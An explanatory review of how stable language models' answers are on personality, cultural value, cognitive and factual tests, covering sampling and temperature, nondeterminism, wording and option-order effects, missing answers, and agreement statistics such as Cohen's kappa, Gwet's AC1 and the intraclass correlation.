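# How stable language models' answers are on tests of personality, cultural values, cognitive ability and factual knowledge

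## What it means to give a language model a psychological test

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes, such as personality, values and intelligence, with standardised tests. In recent years researchers have given these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have reported the scores much as a psychologist would report a person's. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces the idea back to 1964, when a researcher named Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests.

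A test consists of items, which are single questions or statements. The answers to several items combine into a score for a construct, which is something the tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as extraversion or working memory. For language models, Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean only a systematic pattern in the model's responses, and they make no claim about feelings or an inner life behind it. In this sense, "This model is agreeable" summarizes some of the model's answers. The summary is useful only if the model gives similar answers when somebody repeats the test, and if those answers are related to agreeableness.

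### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far, including the user's prompt, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A researcher gives a model a questionnaire by putting an item and some instructions into the prompt and reading a number or a letter from the reply.

The software then picks one token, usually by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that after the statement "I enjoy parties" a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.60, the answer 3 a probability of 0.25 and the answer 5 a probability of 0.15. Two runs, meaning two independent administrations of the same prompt, will then agree only about 45% of the time (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445), even though the model has not changed.

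Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the answer 4 from 60% to about 81%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and in theory the output never varies.

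In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 requests to a Qwen model at temperature 0, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", produced 80 different texts. The server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then shifts the results slightly, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, so this probably affects a one-digit reply to a questionnaire less than a long answer, or a digit that follows several paragraphs of reasoning. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.7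 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default.

A model's answers may differ between tests because of the random draw, but also because the model behind a name may change. A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Each snapshot has its own name, often with a date in it. Companies also offer aliases, names that can later point to a different snapshot. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced three models in the GPT-5.6 family and an alias, "gpt-5.6", that sends requests to one of them. A researcher who wants to test the same model again therefore needs the snapshot's name. Some snapshot names have no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that, from the 4.6 generation on, a dateless name such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to a fixed snapshot. Even then, Anthropic may alter the software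 around the weights, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

### The four kinds of test

Personality inventories are the most familiar kind. Most of those that researchers give to models follow the Big Five, a description of personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, respondents rate 44 short statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score for a trait is the average over its items, as Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, describe. The IPIP-NEO covers the same traits in 300 items, with shorter versions of 120 and 60. An item in this style would be:

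> I am someone who strikes up conversations with strangers. (1 to 5)

Agreeing with this item raises the extraversion score. Inventories also contain reverse-keyed items, such as "I am someone who would rather stay home than go to a party", for which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. The scorer reverses these ratings, so a 5 counts as a 1.

Some newer tests use hypothetical scenarios instead of asking the model to describe itself. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of TRAIT, a collection of 8,000 scenarios written for AI models, each with a response task.

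Cultural value surveys look much like personality inventories on the page, but they serve to compare societies. The Values Survey Module comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, and fixed formulas turn the average answers of a national sample into scores on dimensions such as individualism. The World Values Survey is an international research programme that has polled samples of national populations since 1981, on subjects from religion to child-rearing. An item might read:

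> A good employee follows a manager's instruction even when it seems mistaken. (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree)

Cognitive ability tests set problems. The Wechsler scales, the best-known intelligence tests for individuals, consist of subtests: in Digit Span the examiner reads out a series of digits for the person to repeat, and in Matrix Reasoning the person completes a pattern. For a model that reads only text, a researcher can put a matrix into words:

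> Row 1: one circle, two circles, three circles. Row 2: one square, two squares, three squares. Row 3: one triangle, two triangles, ? (Answer: three triangles)

Factual questions test what a model has retained from its training data rather than what it can work out. The border with the previous kind is not sharp, since a vocabulary subtest in an intelligence scale also draws on stored knowledge. A typical question is:

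> Which chemical element has the atomic number 26? (Answer: iron)

### Items with and without a keyed answer

The matrix and the question about iron each have a keyed answer, the one the scorer counts as correct, but the statements about strangers and managers do not. No rating from 1 to 5 on a personality item is wrong, although the item does have a scoring direction, hence the term "reverse-keyed". According to Ye and colleagues, personality tests measure typical behaviour, while cognitive tests measure speed or accuracy, and a higher score on a cognitive test means better performance.

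A model's answers can therefore be consistent without being correct. If a researcher asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" twenty times and it replies "Sydney" every time, its answers are perfectly consistent but wrong. The researcher can measure both consistency and accuracy here because the question has an answer key. The personality item "I am someone who strikes up conversations with strangers" has no key, so twenty ratings of 4 show only that the model is consistent. To find out whether the 4 describes the model accurately, the researcher needs other evidence, such as how the model behaves in conversation.

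On a test with an answer key, high accuracy also makes answers consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model answers 95% of the items correctly in each of two runs, the runs can disagree on at most 10% of the items, because the answers match wherever both are correct. As models improve on such a test, their answers therefore become more consistent almost automatically. This doesn't happen on a personality inventory, which has no right answers. If models seem "more stable" on facts than on personality, part of the difference may come from factual questions having right answers.

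### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats when it should. A reliable model can still give different answers to different questions, just as a reliable thermometer shows different temperatures in January and July. The score should stay the same when researchers run the same prompt again, give the same model the test again after an interval (a retest), or change the wording but not the meaning of the question, such as by paraphrasing it or reordering the answer options. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ye and colleagues report that in closed-choice personality tests, models often answer the items of a scale consistently with one another, but their scores shift when researchers rephrase the prompt.

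Psychologists mostly assume that people have fairly stable traits, so they treat poor reliability as evidence against the questionnaire. Ye and colleagues point out that researchers can't assume this about language models. An unsteady score may come from a badly designed test or from a model whose answers depend heavily on context, and researchers can't tell which from a single unreliable result.

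Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is named after. Psychologists introduced the concept because they were testing attributes, such as personality, that nobody can check directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example that a high score on an intelligence test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. An accountant who reads no Hungarian will score close to zero whenever she takes a written arithmetic test in Hungarian. Her score is reliable, but it measures her Hungarian. Similarly, if the items of a reasoning test were in a language model's training data, the model may score high in every run by recalling the answers. A model that agrees with every statement on a personality inventory will also get the same profile each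 time, whatever the statements are about.

A test cannot be valid unless it is reliable. If a model's extraversion score swings from 2 to 5 between identical runs, no single score can be a good measure of a lasting trait. Reliability is therefore the first thing to check, and it is easier to check than validity. Validity takes separate evidence, which researchers often do not supply. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research, and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for construct validity. Tests borrowed from psychology have an added difficulty, because decades of validation on people do not show that the same questions measure the same construct in a language model.

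### How stable human scores are

Claims about models usually compare them with people, whose scores are stable but far from fixed. Psychologists mostly report a retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their position relative to the others and 0 if the first set of scores doesn't help predict the second. For the BFI-44, a reasonable figure is 0.7 to 0.8 over some weeks. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports correlations from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.77 for extraversion after five to six weeks, and cites an earlier study that found 0.76 to 0.83 after two weeks. The correlation falls over longer periods. Among medical students in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, the average for the five traits was about 0.68 over three years and 0.56 over six.

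Human values look somewhat less stable, though the figures depend on how finely researchers divide the values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed nine values, such as security and achievement, and found an average correlation of about 0.53 between successive survey waves one to three years apart, and 0.44 over twelve years. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* grouped values into four broad classes and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two waves. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a sample of 2,875 Australian adults, the values people held to be more important tended to change less over two years.

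Cognitive scores are the most stable. *A longitudinal resource for mapping interindividual variation in the aging connectome* reports stability coefficients for people tested yearly on a short Wechsler scale: 0.77 for Matrix Reasoning, about 0.8 for Vocabulary and 0.90 for Block Design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks. In *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, IQ at age 11 correlated at 0.72 with a reading-based ability test at age 77, which is high for two different tests taken 66 years apart.

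These numbers are hard to compare with a model's scores because they measure whether people keep their rank in a group, and a whole group's scores can shift without changing the ranks much. The medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, a large change, but the correlation was still 0.50. A single model has no rank, so its repeated scores can't produce such a correlation. People also remember earlier tests, and in the yearly Wechsler data their scores rose with practice, whereas a model that starts from an empty conversation carries nothing over from the last session. A fairer comparison gives people and models the same test repeatedly and measures how much each subject's score changes. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with personality scales and found that the models'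 scores fluctuated significantly more.

### Who uses the scores

One use of these tests is to describe products. Dong and colleagues open their survey with "psychological ID" cards, on which Gemini has high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness with low neuroticism, and Claude has high extraversion and "higher Machiavellianism", a tendency to manipulate others. The cards name model families but not versions, so a reader cannot tell which version was tested or whether the description fits the one now on sale. Developers also use questionnaires to check whether they have given a chatbot the character they intended. *FATE-5* (2026), which concerns adjustable Big Five traits, uses different inventories for training and evaluation and adds a test in dialogue, a sensible precaution in case a model has only learned to answer one questionnaire.

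Safety researchers hope to use personality or value profiles as a warning of harmful behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite work in which models with better safety training had a distinct personality profile, and in which changing a model's personality improved its handling of privacy and fairness. Other researchers predicted safety scores from values measured in free-form text instead of questionnaire ratings. The experiments that change a model's personality are more persuasive than correlations across models, which could arise just because newer models have had more training of every sort.

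Social scientists have tried using models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which would be far cheaper than polling people. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, asks for that person's answers, and repeats this for a whole imagined population. For this use, the answers need to vary from person to person as they do in a real population. A model that gave the same opinion for a thousand imagined people would be perfectly consistent but useless as a poll. The evidence that models can reproduce the spread of human opinion is mixed. Ye and colleagues list two models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, for which studies report a close match after suitable prompting or further training. They also give a much longer list of models, again including GPT-3.5-Turbo, for which studies suggest otherwise.

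## Setting up the test: settings, wording changes and how answers are read

### One respondent or many

A model can fill in the same questionnaire thousands of times, so a tester has to decide whether to treat the runs as repeated measurements of one respondent or as separate respondents.

Two studies with Hofstede's Values Survey Module treated each run as one respondent. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models with seven prompts, six of which named a country. They called each of the 56 combinations of model and prompt a population and ran the 24-question survey 50 times for each, because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), the same researchers used 20 runs per population, Hofstede's minimum. They set the temperature to its maximum in the first study and to 2 in the second so that the answers would vary as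 they do among people.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, treats conversations as comparable to respondents because a model learns from text by millions of people, and one conversation might bring out one point of view among many. People's opinions are correlated. For example, somebody who wants a larger role for religion is also more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. To check whether conversations behave like respondents, Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers, across people in each country and across conversations with each of four small models. By his measure of distance, the correlation patterns of any two countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The models' patterns were between 1.17 and 2.13 from the American one, so the conversations did not resemble a group of American respondents.

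The more basic objection is that the runs are not independent people, because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, all runs of a model share the same weights and training history. Separate runs may be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers, just as a thousand rolls of one die are independent. A tester can learn a lot about that die from the rolls, but very little about dice in general. The tester can also make the imaginary population look more or less diverse by changing the settings. In the earlier example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability that the model answers 4 from 60% to about 47%.

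Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three units that are easily confused. The unit of observation is a single response to a single item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, and the unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. A study that compares models has as many experimental units as models, however many runs it makes. Analysing the runs as if they were participants is called pseudoreplication.

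Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, give an idea of the size of the error. They presented 20 models with 225 scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and asked most models about each scenario 30 times at temperature 0. That makes 6,750 answers per model. A formula from survey sampling converts them into an equivalent number of independent answers:

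effective sample size = N / (1 + ρ(k − 1))

Here N is the total number of answers, k is the number of runs per item, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. ρ equals 1 if all runs of an item agree, and 0 if two runs of one item are no more alike than answers to different items. The median ρ was 0.985, so 6,750 answers gave about as much information as 228 independent ones, or roughly one per scenario. Treating all 6,750 as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

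Readers can spot this mistake in a published study when the sample size equals the number of runs and the error bars shrink as the researcher adds runs of the same model. Even the number of models can overstate the sample size. Two of the 20 models in the panel, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to every scenario that both could answer, so Didenko and colleagues concluded that they had tested only 19 distinct models.

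### Snapshot, system prompt and temperature

Lin advises researchers to use a company's programming interface (API) instead of its chat website. The API lets them name an exact model snapshot, while the website may add memories of earlier chats or the user's own standing instructions. Researchers should also record the date of each request, because companies sometimes change models without notice, and the system prompt, which is the instructions a developer places before the user's first message. An empty system prompt is the easiest to reproduce, but a product's own system prompt is closer to what its users encounter. If two studies of the same snapshot disagree, a difference in system prompts is one of the first things to look for.

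Low temperatures make answers easier to repeat, while higher ones show how the answers are spread. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which reran 14 studies with models in place of human participants, found that high temperatures produced fewer usable answers and low ones produced almost no variation. This lack of variation exaggerated the effects, because a standardised effect size divides a difference by the spread of the answers.

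Temperature affects the consistency of some models more than others. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice knowledge question ten times and counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine replies matched. When the temperature was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of consistently answered questions fell from 79% to 50% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 98% to 94% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

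Many researchers choose temperature 0 because it removes the random draw, but answers still depend on wording and can even become more sensitive to it. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 55% and the answer 2 a probability of 45%, and a paraphrase reverses the probabilities. At temperature 1, the average over many runs moves from 3.1 to 2.9. At temperature 0, the answer jumps from 4 to 2, even though repeating either wording would give the same answer every time.

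The most likely answer may also be a poor summary of the model. Libovický measured how far models' answers were from the average American's, as a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, the difference was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With sampling, the model's answers resembled those of a Western country, but with greedy decoding they were further from Americans' answers than Iranians' answers are.

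### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

On a hosted model, the arithmetic depends on how many other requests the server is processing, as the previous section described. A researcher who runs an open model on their own machines can prevent this. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that LMSYS's software can keep the arithmetic the same however many requests it processes at once, but runs about 34% slower on average when it does. The software also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that even answers at higher temperatures repeat exactly. For hosted models, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that OpenAI offers a seed and a "system_fingerprint" code, which helps users track changes in the system but does not guarantee identical answers.

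For short answers, the remaining variation is usually small. In the scenarios of Didenko and colleagues, the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time at temperature 0, and the least consistent model, Sonar Pro, did so 91.7% of the time. But *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs, most of all for reasoning models.

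Some models ignore the temperature setting. Claude 5 Sonnet does, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, the researcher sent GPT-5.5 a request with the temperature at 1.5, and the model used its internal default instead. This is worse than an error message, because the researcher may report a setting that never applied. It may have happened in the two Hofstede studies, since both included GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). The maximum temperature also differs between companies. Anthropic documents a range from 0 to 1 for Claude, while Luther and Brown used 2 in their DeepSeek study. A simple check is to send the same open-ended prompt twenty times at a low temperature and twenty times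 at a high one. If the variety of the replies does not change, the setting probably has no effect.

### Reasoning and conversation history

A tester can ask for a bare number or let the model reason first. Bare numbers take little compute and are easy to score, but reasoning is closer to how people use chatbots, so Libovický recommends it, along with sampling dozens of answers. In his data, reasoning brought a Llama model's answers slightly closer to Americans' when he sampled them (from 0.073 to 0.059), but moved Mistral's further away under greedy decoding (from 0.094 to 0.188). He tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for larger ones. The choice should at least be the same for every model in a comparison. This is getting harder because some models, such as Claude 5 Sonnet, offer only "adaptive" reasoning, in which the model itself sets how much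 it reasons. The length of the reasoning can then vary between runs, so it is worth recording.

The tester must also choose whether to ask each item in a fresh conversation or the whole questionnaire in one. Fresh conversations keep the answers from influencing one another. A single conversation is closer to how a person fills in a form and lets the researcher study how answers within a session relate to one another, as Libovický did. But the model then sees its earlier answers and may continue their pattern. Lin warns that very high agreement among the items of a scale can come from a model making its answers fit together instead of responding to each item. A tester can detect this by shuffling the items, because the scores will change if an item's answer depends on what came before it.

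Identical answers can also result from a technical fault. Some research software stores replies and returns the old one when a request is repeated, so twenty runs contain only one real answer. Lin suggests switching off this storage or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off is better, because an identifier slightly changes the prompt's wording.

### Changes to the wording

The table shows how each change should affect the answer to the value item from the previous section, "A good employee follows a manager's instruction even when it seems mistaken".

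| Change | Example | Expected effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "A good employee does what a manager asks even if it looks like an error" | None |
| Negation | "A good employee does not follow a manager's instruction when it seems mistaken" | Reverses |
| Item order | The statement comes last in the questionnaire instead of first | None |
| Option order | "Strongly agree" stands at the top of the list instead of the bottom | None |
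| Scale direction | 1 means "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree" | The number changes but the opinion does not |
| Option labels | A to E instead of 1 to 5 | None |
| Number of scale points | Seven points instead of five | About the same relative position |
| Tone | "Kindly rate this statement" or "Rate this now" | None |
| Language | The same item in Russian | None, if the translation is exact |
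| Assigned persona | "You are an army officer" | May change, since this is a new question |

Assigning a persona should be treated separately from the other changes. If a model agrees more strongly with an item when told to answer as an army officer, it has followed the instruction, and the difference should not count as unreliability. The officer's answer should still remain stable when the tester paraphrases the item. Changing the language is a borderline case, because a word such as "obedience" may carry different associations in another language and some users would want a model to answer in keeping with local norms. It is therefore best to report results for each language separately rather than pool them with results for paraphrases.

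Some changes alter two things at once. In an example from *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a question about the importance of religion appears once with 1 for "very important" and once with 1 for "not at all important". The numbers run from 1 to 4 down the page both times, so the reversal changes both the position of each option and its number. If the answer shifts, we can't tell which change caused it.

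Lin advises against using published human items word for word, since the model may have seen them, and typical answers to them, in training. But paraphrasing can add noise. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and Ahmad in which returning to the original survey wording reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of the most unstable item from 1.45 to 0.95. A sensible compromise is to include the original among several wordings and check whether its results differ.

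In an early study, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several of these changes. They asked 17 models at temperature 0 whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires, and compared the answers before and after each change. Adding one space after the final colon of the prompt reduced the share of valid answers from Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 100% to 0%. GPT-4 almost always gave a valid answer, but between 5% and 12% of its answers changed with formatting unrelated to the content.

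The 15 models that answered well enough for further tests were more consistent when the options changed. Most gave the same answer more than 70% of the time when Shu and colleagues swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", and they were mostly consistent when "True" and "False" replaced them. The models had much more trouble with negation. A model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its opposite, but ten of the 15 did this only about as often as random answers would (50%), or less often. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed a 60% threshold on all four tests, which covered option order, option labels and two forms of negation.

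A model that says "Yes" to everything would score 100% on the first two of these tests and 0% on negation. A test of wording changes should therefore include negated items to detect response bias, the tendency to choose one end of the scale or one option label whatever the item says. Shu and colleagues also tried to make models more consistent by giving them a persona, but consistency under negation fell on average, even with the bland instruction "You are a normal person". The percentages do not describe current systems, because the models tested are old and, apart from the GPT models, had at most 13 billion parameters.

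*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human survey respondents and found that two-point scales made the match substantially worse, while scales with four or more points gave similar results. Scale format also affects people's answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites a survey experiment in which labelling a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, instead of 1 to 7, moved answers towards the positive end.

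### The position of the options

Models often favour an option because of its position or label. Didenko and colleagues summarise experiments by Zheng and colleagues with 1,000 four-option questions, balanced so that no letter should be chosen more often than another. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C. Most of the preference seemed to come from the letters, since it shrank when Zheng and colleagues removed them. Because models favour different options, a fixed order can create differences between models that have nothing to do with the questions.

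Reversing the order of the options on a rating scale can change answers substantially. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it moved the average answer of a small Phi-3 model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly a whole step on a five-point scale, and always towards options later in the list. The study suggests that the model's small size may be one reason. *Stance Drift* (2026) found a much smaller effect, with a summary score of 0.570 in the usual order and 0.584 in reverse. But a summary score can stay the same when individual answers change in opposite directions, so this is weak evidence that the order did not matter for single items.

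The standard remedy is counterbalancing, or asking each item with its answer options in both orders. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) does this, drops the option labels and averages the two answers. But the average alone can mislead. A model that always picks the last option on a five-point scale will score 5 in one order and 1 in the other, and its average of 3 will look like a moderate opinion. Testers should therefore also report the conflict rate, which is the share of items on which the model's choice changes when the order is reversed.

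Didenko and colleagues presented the options in their scenarios in a fixed order. A keyword check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and in 129 of these it was the second option. A model that simply preferred second options would therefore look secular and emancipative. A pilot test had found no substantial effect of order, but its records do not give the number of items or the models. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to repeat the test with both orders on some of the models.

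### Reading the answer

Most researchers make the model choose from a fixed set of answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), for example, uses a prompt that lists six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and any reply that contains other words is rejected. Forced answers are easy to score and compare, but they can also make a model appear to have an opinion it doesn't hold. When GPT-4 could freely answer six questions from CDEval, an earlier test of cultural values, five of its replies were balanced and took no side. Researchers disagree about how much the format matters. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which answers were fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open questions. In another study, STONIC, a model's value profile from a questionnaire was almost unrelated to the profile from its free-text replies, with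 a median rank correlation of 0.04.

Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use, but coding them introduces errors. For example, a program that looks for the first digit will read "I would not go as high as 5" as a 5. Keeping the full replies lets others check the coding, and a person who reads fifty of them will usually notice if the program is bad.

A researcher can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" to "5" instead of waiting for a written answer. One request then gives the whole distribution. However, commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities, and the first token may not represent what the model would have written, for example if the full reply begins with "I" and ends in a refusal. If the model reasons first, the probabilities depend on that particular reasoning, so the researcher still has to repeat the run. Of the 25 earlier survey studies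 that Libovický lists, five used token probabilities and at least seven took only one sampled answer per question, which is too few to separate a model's opinion from chance.

Refusals and unreadable replies are missing data. Suppose a model gets 20 items, refuses eight of them in every run, and gives the same rating every time on six of the other twelve. If "refused" is counted as an answer, 70% of the items appear stable. The correct result is that 50% of the answered items are stable and 40% of all items are missing. The error favours cautious models, because a model that refused everything would appear perfectly stable. Filling each gap with the model's most common answer also inflates stability, because it adds agreement that nobody observed.

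Explicit refusals may be only a small part of the missing answers. In the English version of their test, Didenko and colleagues found 2,658 unusable replies out of 148,500 (1.8%). Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable. The unusable replies were also unevenly spread, and four models had between 5 and 11 scenarios with no usable run. Testers should therefore report missing answers by model and by item, along with anything they removed beforehand. Luther and Brown dropped Gemini from their comparison of eight models because it often gave unrelated answers, and Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably have refused to answer. Such decisions are reasonable, but the results then describe only the models and questions that remained.

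### Counting the queries

A small study of the BFI-44 might use four model snapshots and three test dates. For each item it might have four statements (the original, two paraphrases and a negation) and show each with the options in both orders, which makes eight wordings. With five runs of each, every one in a fresh conversation, the number of queries is:

4 models × 44 items × 8 wordings × 5 runs × 3 dates = 21,120

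The study still has only four models and 44 items. Testing one persona in the same way would add a separate condition and double the total.

If there is money for more, extra wordings usually help more than extra runs. Suppose that, once the tester has reversed the answers to the negated statements, differences between wordings contribute a variance of 0.20 to a rating and the random draw contributes another 0.20. With W wordings and R runs of each, the variance of an item's average on one date is approximately

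0.20/W + 0.20/(W × R)

This gives a variance of 0.030 for the design above. Going from 5 to 20 runs raises the number of queries to 84,480 and lowers the variance only to 0.026. Going from 8 to 16 wordings instead takes 42,240 queries and halves the variance to 0.015. The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of the ways to ask the question, so it is only a rough guide when they are chosen deliberately, for example to compare option orders.

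Published results support this. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 runs raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. For the same cost, six repeats in one order gave 60.9% agreement with human judges, while three repeats combined with changes of order gave 62.5%. To decide how many runs to do, Lin suggests setting a target in advance, such as continuing until the 95% confidence interval of the average score is within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. That interval reflects only random variation between runs, so the tester has to apply the rule to each wording separately.

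## Choosing a statistic for consistency

Researchers use several statistics to measure how well answers match when a test is repeated. Different statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers.

Most of these statistics can compare runs, wordings or dates, so a published figure means little unless the paper states which of these it compares. The statistic's name doesn't always make this clear. Lin uses "test-retest reliability" for consistency across runs of the same prompt. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which simulates survey respondents, avoids the term for such runs because a human retest also reflects changes in people over time. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs, but this shows only that the models give similar answers from one conversation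 to the next.

### A small data set

In the invented ratings below, three models rate four wordings of the statement "I am someone who strikes up conversations with strangers" from 1 to 5, once in March and once in June.

| Model | Date | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | June | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | March | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
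| B | June | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | March | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | June | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This gives twelve pairs of ratings, one for each combination of model and wording. Ten pairs match, and the other two differ by one point.

### Identical answers and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is the share of identical answers:

p_o = number of matching pairs / number of pairs

Here the share of matching answers is 10/12, or 83%. With more than two runs, a tester can compare every pair. If five runs give 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, six of the ten pairs match, so the share is 60%, although 80% of the runs gave the most common answer. Either figure may appear in a paper as "agreement".

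The share of matching answers doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are, so a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. It also depends on the number of options. A model that answers at random will repeat its answer half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

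p_e is the share of matches we would expect if the March and June ratings were unrelated but each rating stayed as common as it is. In the invented data, 11 of the 12 ratings on each date are 4 and one is 5, so p_e = (11/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.847. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847) = −0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so by this measure the two dates agree slightly less than they would by chance.

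The same thing happens with real data when one answer is very common. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On one question they agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04, because nearly all the trials belonged in one category. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 was 0.88 on that question, and it is 0.83 for the invented ratings.

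AC1 has a drawback for questionnaires, though. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a perfect AC1 of 1, while its kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). The undefined result is arguably better, since such answers can't show whether the items affect the model's answers at all. Weighted kappa, another option for rating scales, gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

### Standard deviation and intraclass correlation

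The standard deviation of an item across R runs, wordings or dates measures how far the answers typically lie from their average x̄:

s = √[Σ(x − x̄)² / (R − 1)]

In the invented data, this statistic is 0 for the ten matching pairs and 0.71 for the other two, averaging 0.12. It is measured in points on the rating scale and does not depend on how other models answer. But interpreting it requires knowing how much models differ, since 0.12 is small if they differ by two points and large if they differ by a tenth of a point. Another limitation is that the statistic is also 0 for a model that always picks the top option.

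The intraclass correlation, or ICC, has a yardstick built in. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it as:

ICC = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect everyone, and the error variance from respondents moving in different directions. To estimate the ICC from n respondents tested k times, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give this formula:

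ICC = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSM − MSE)]

The terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance: MSB between respondents, MSM between measurements (here, dates) and MSE for the remaining error. If we treat each of the twelve combinations of model and wording as a respondent, MSB is 0.076, MSM is 0 and MSE is 0.091, so the ICC is −0.10. The true ICC can't be negative, but Liljequist and colleagues explain that negative estimates occur by chance, especially in small samples, so this one can be read as zero.

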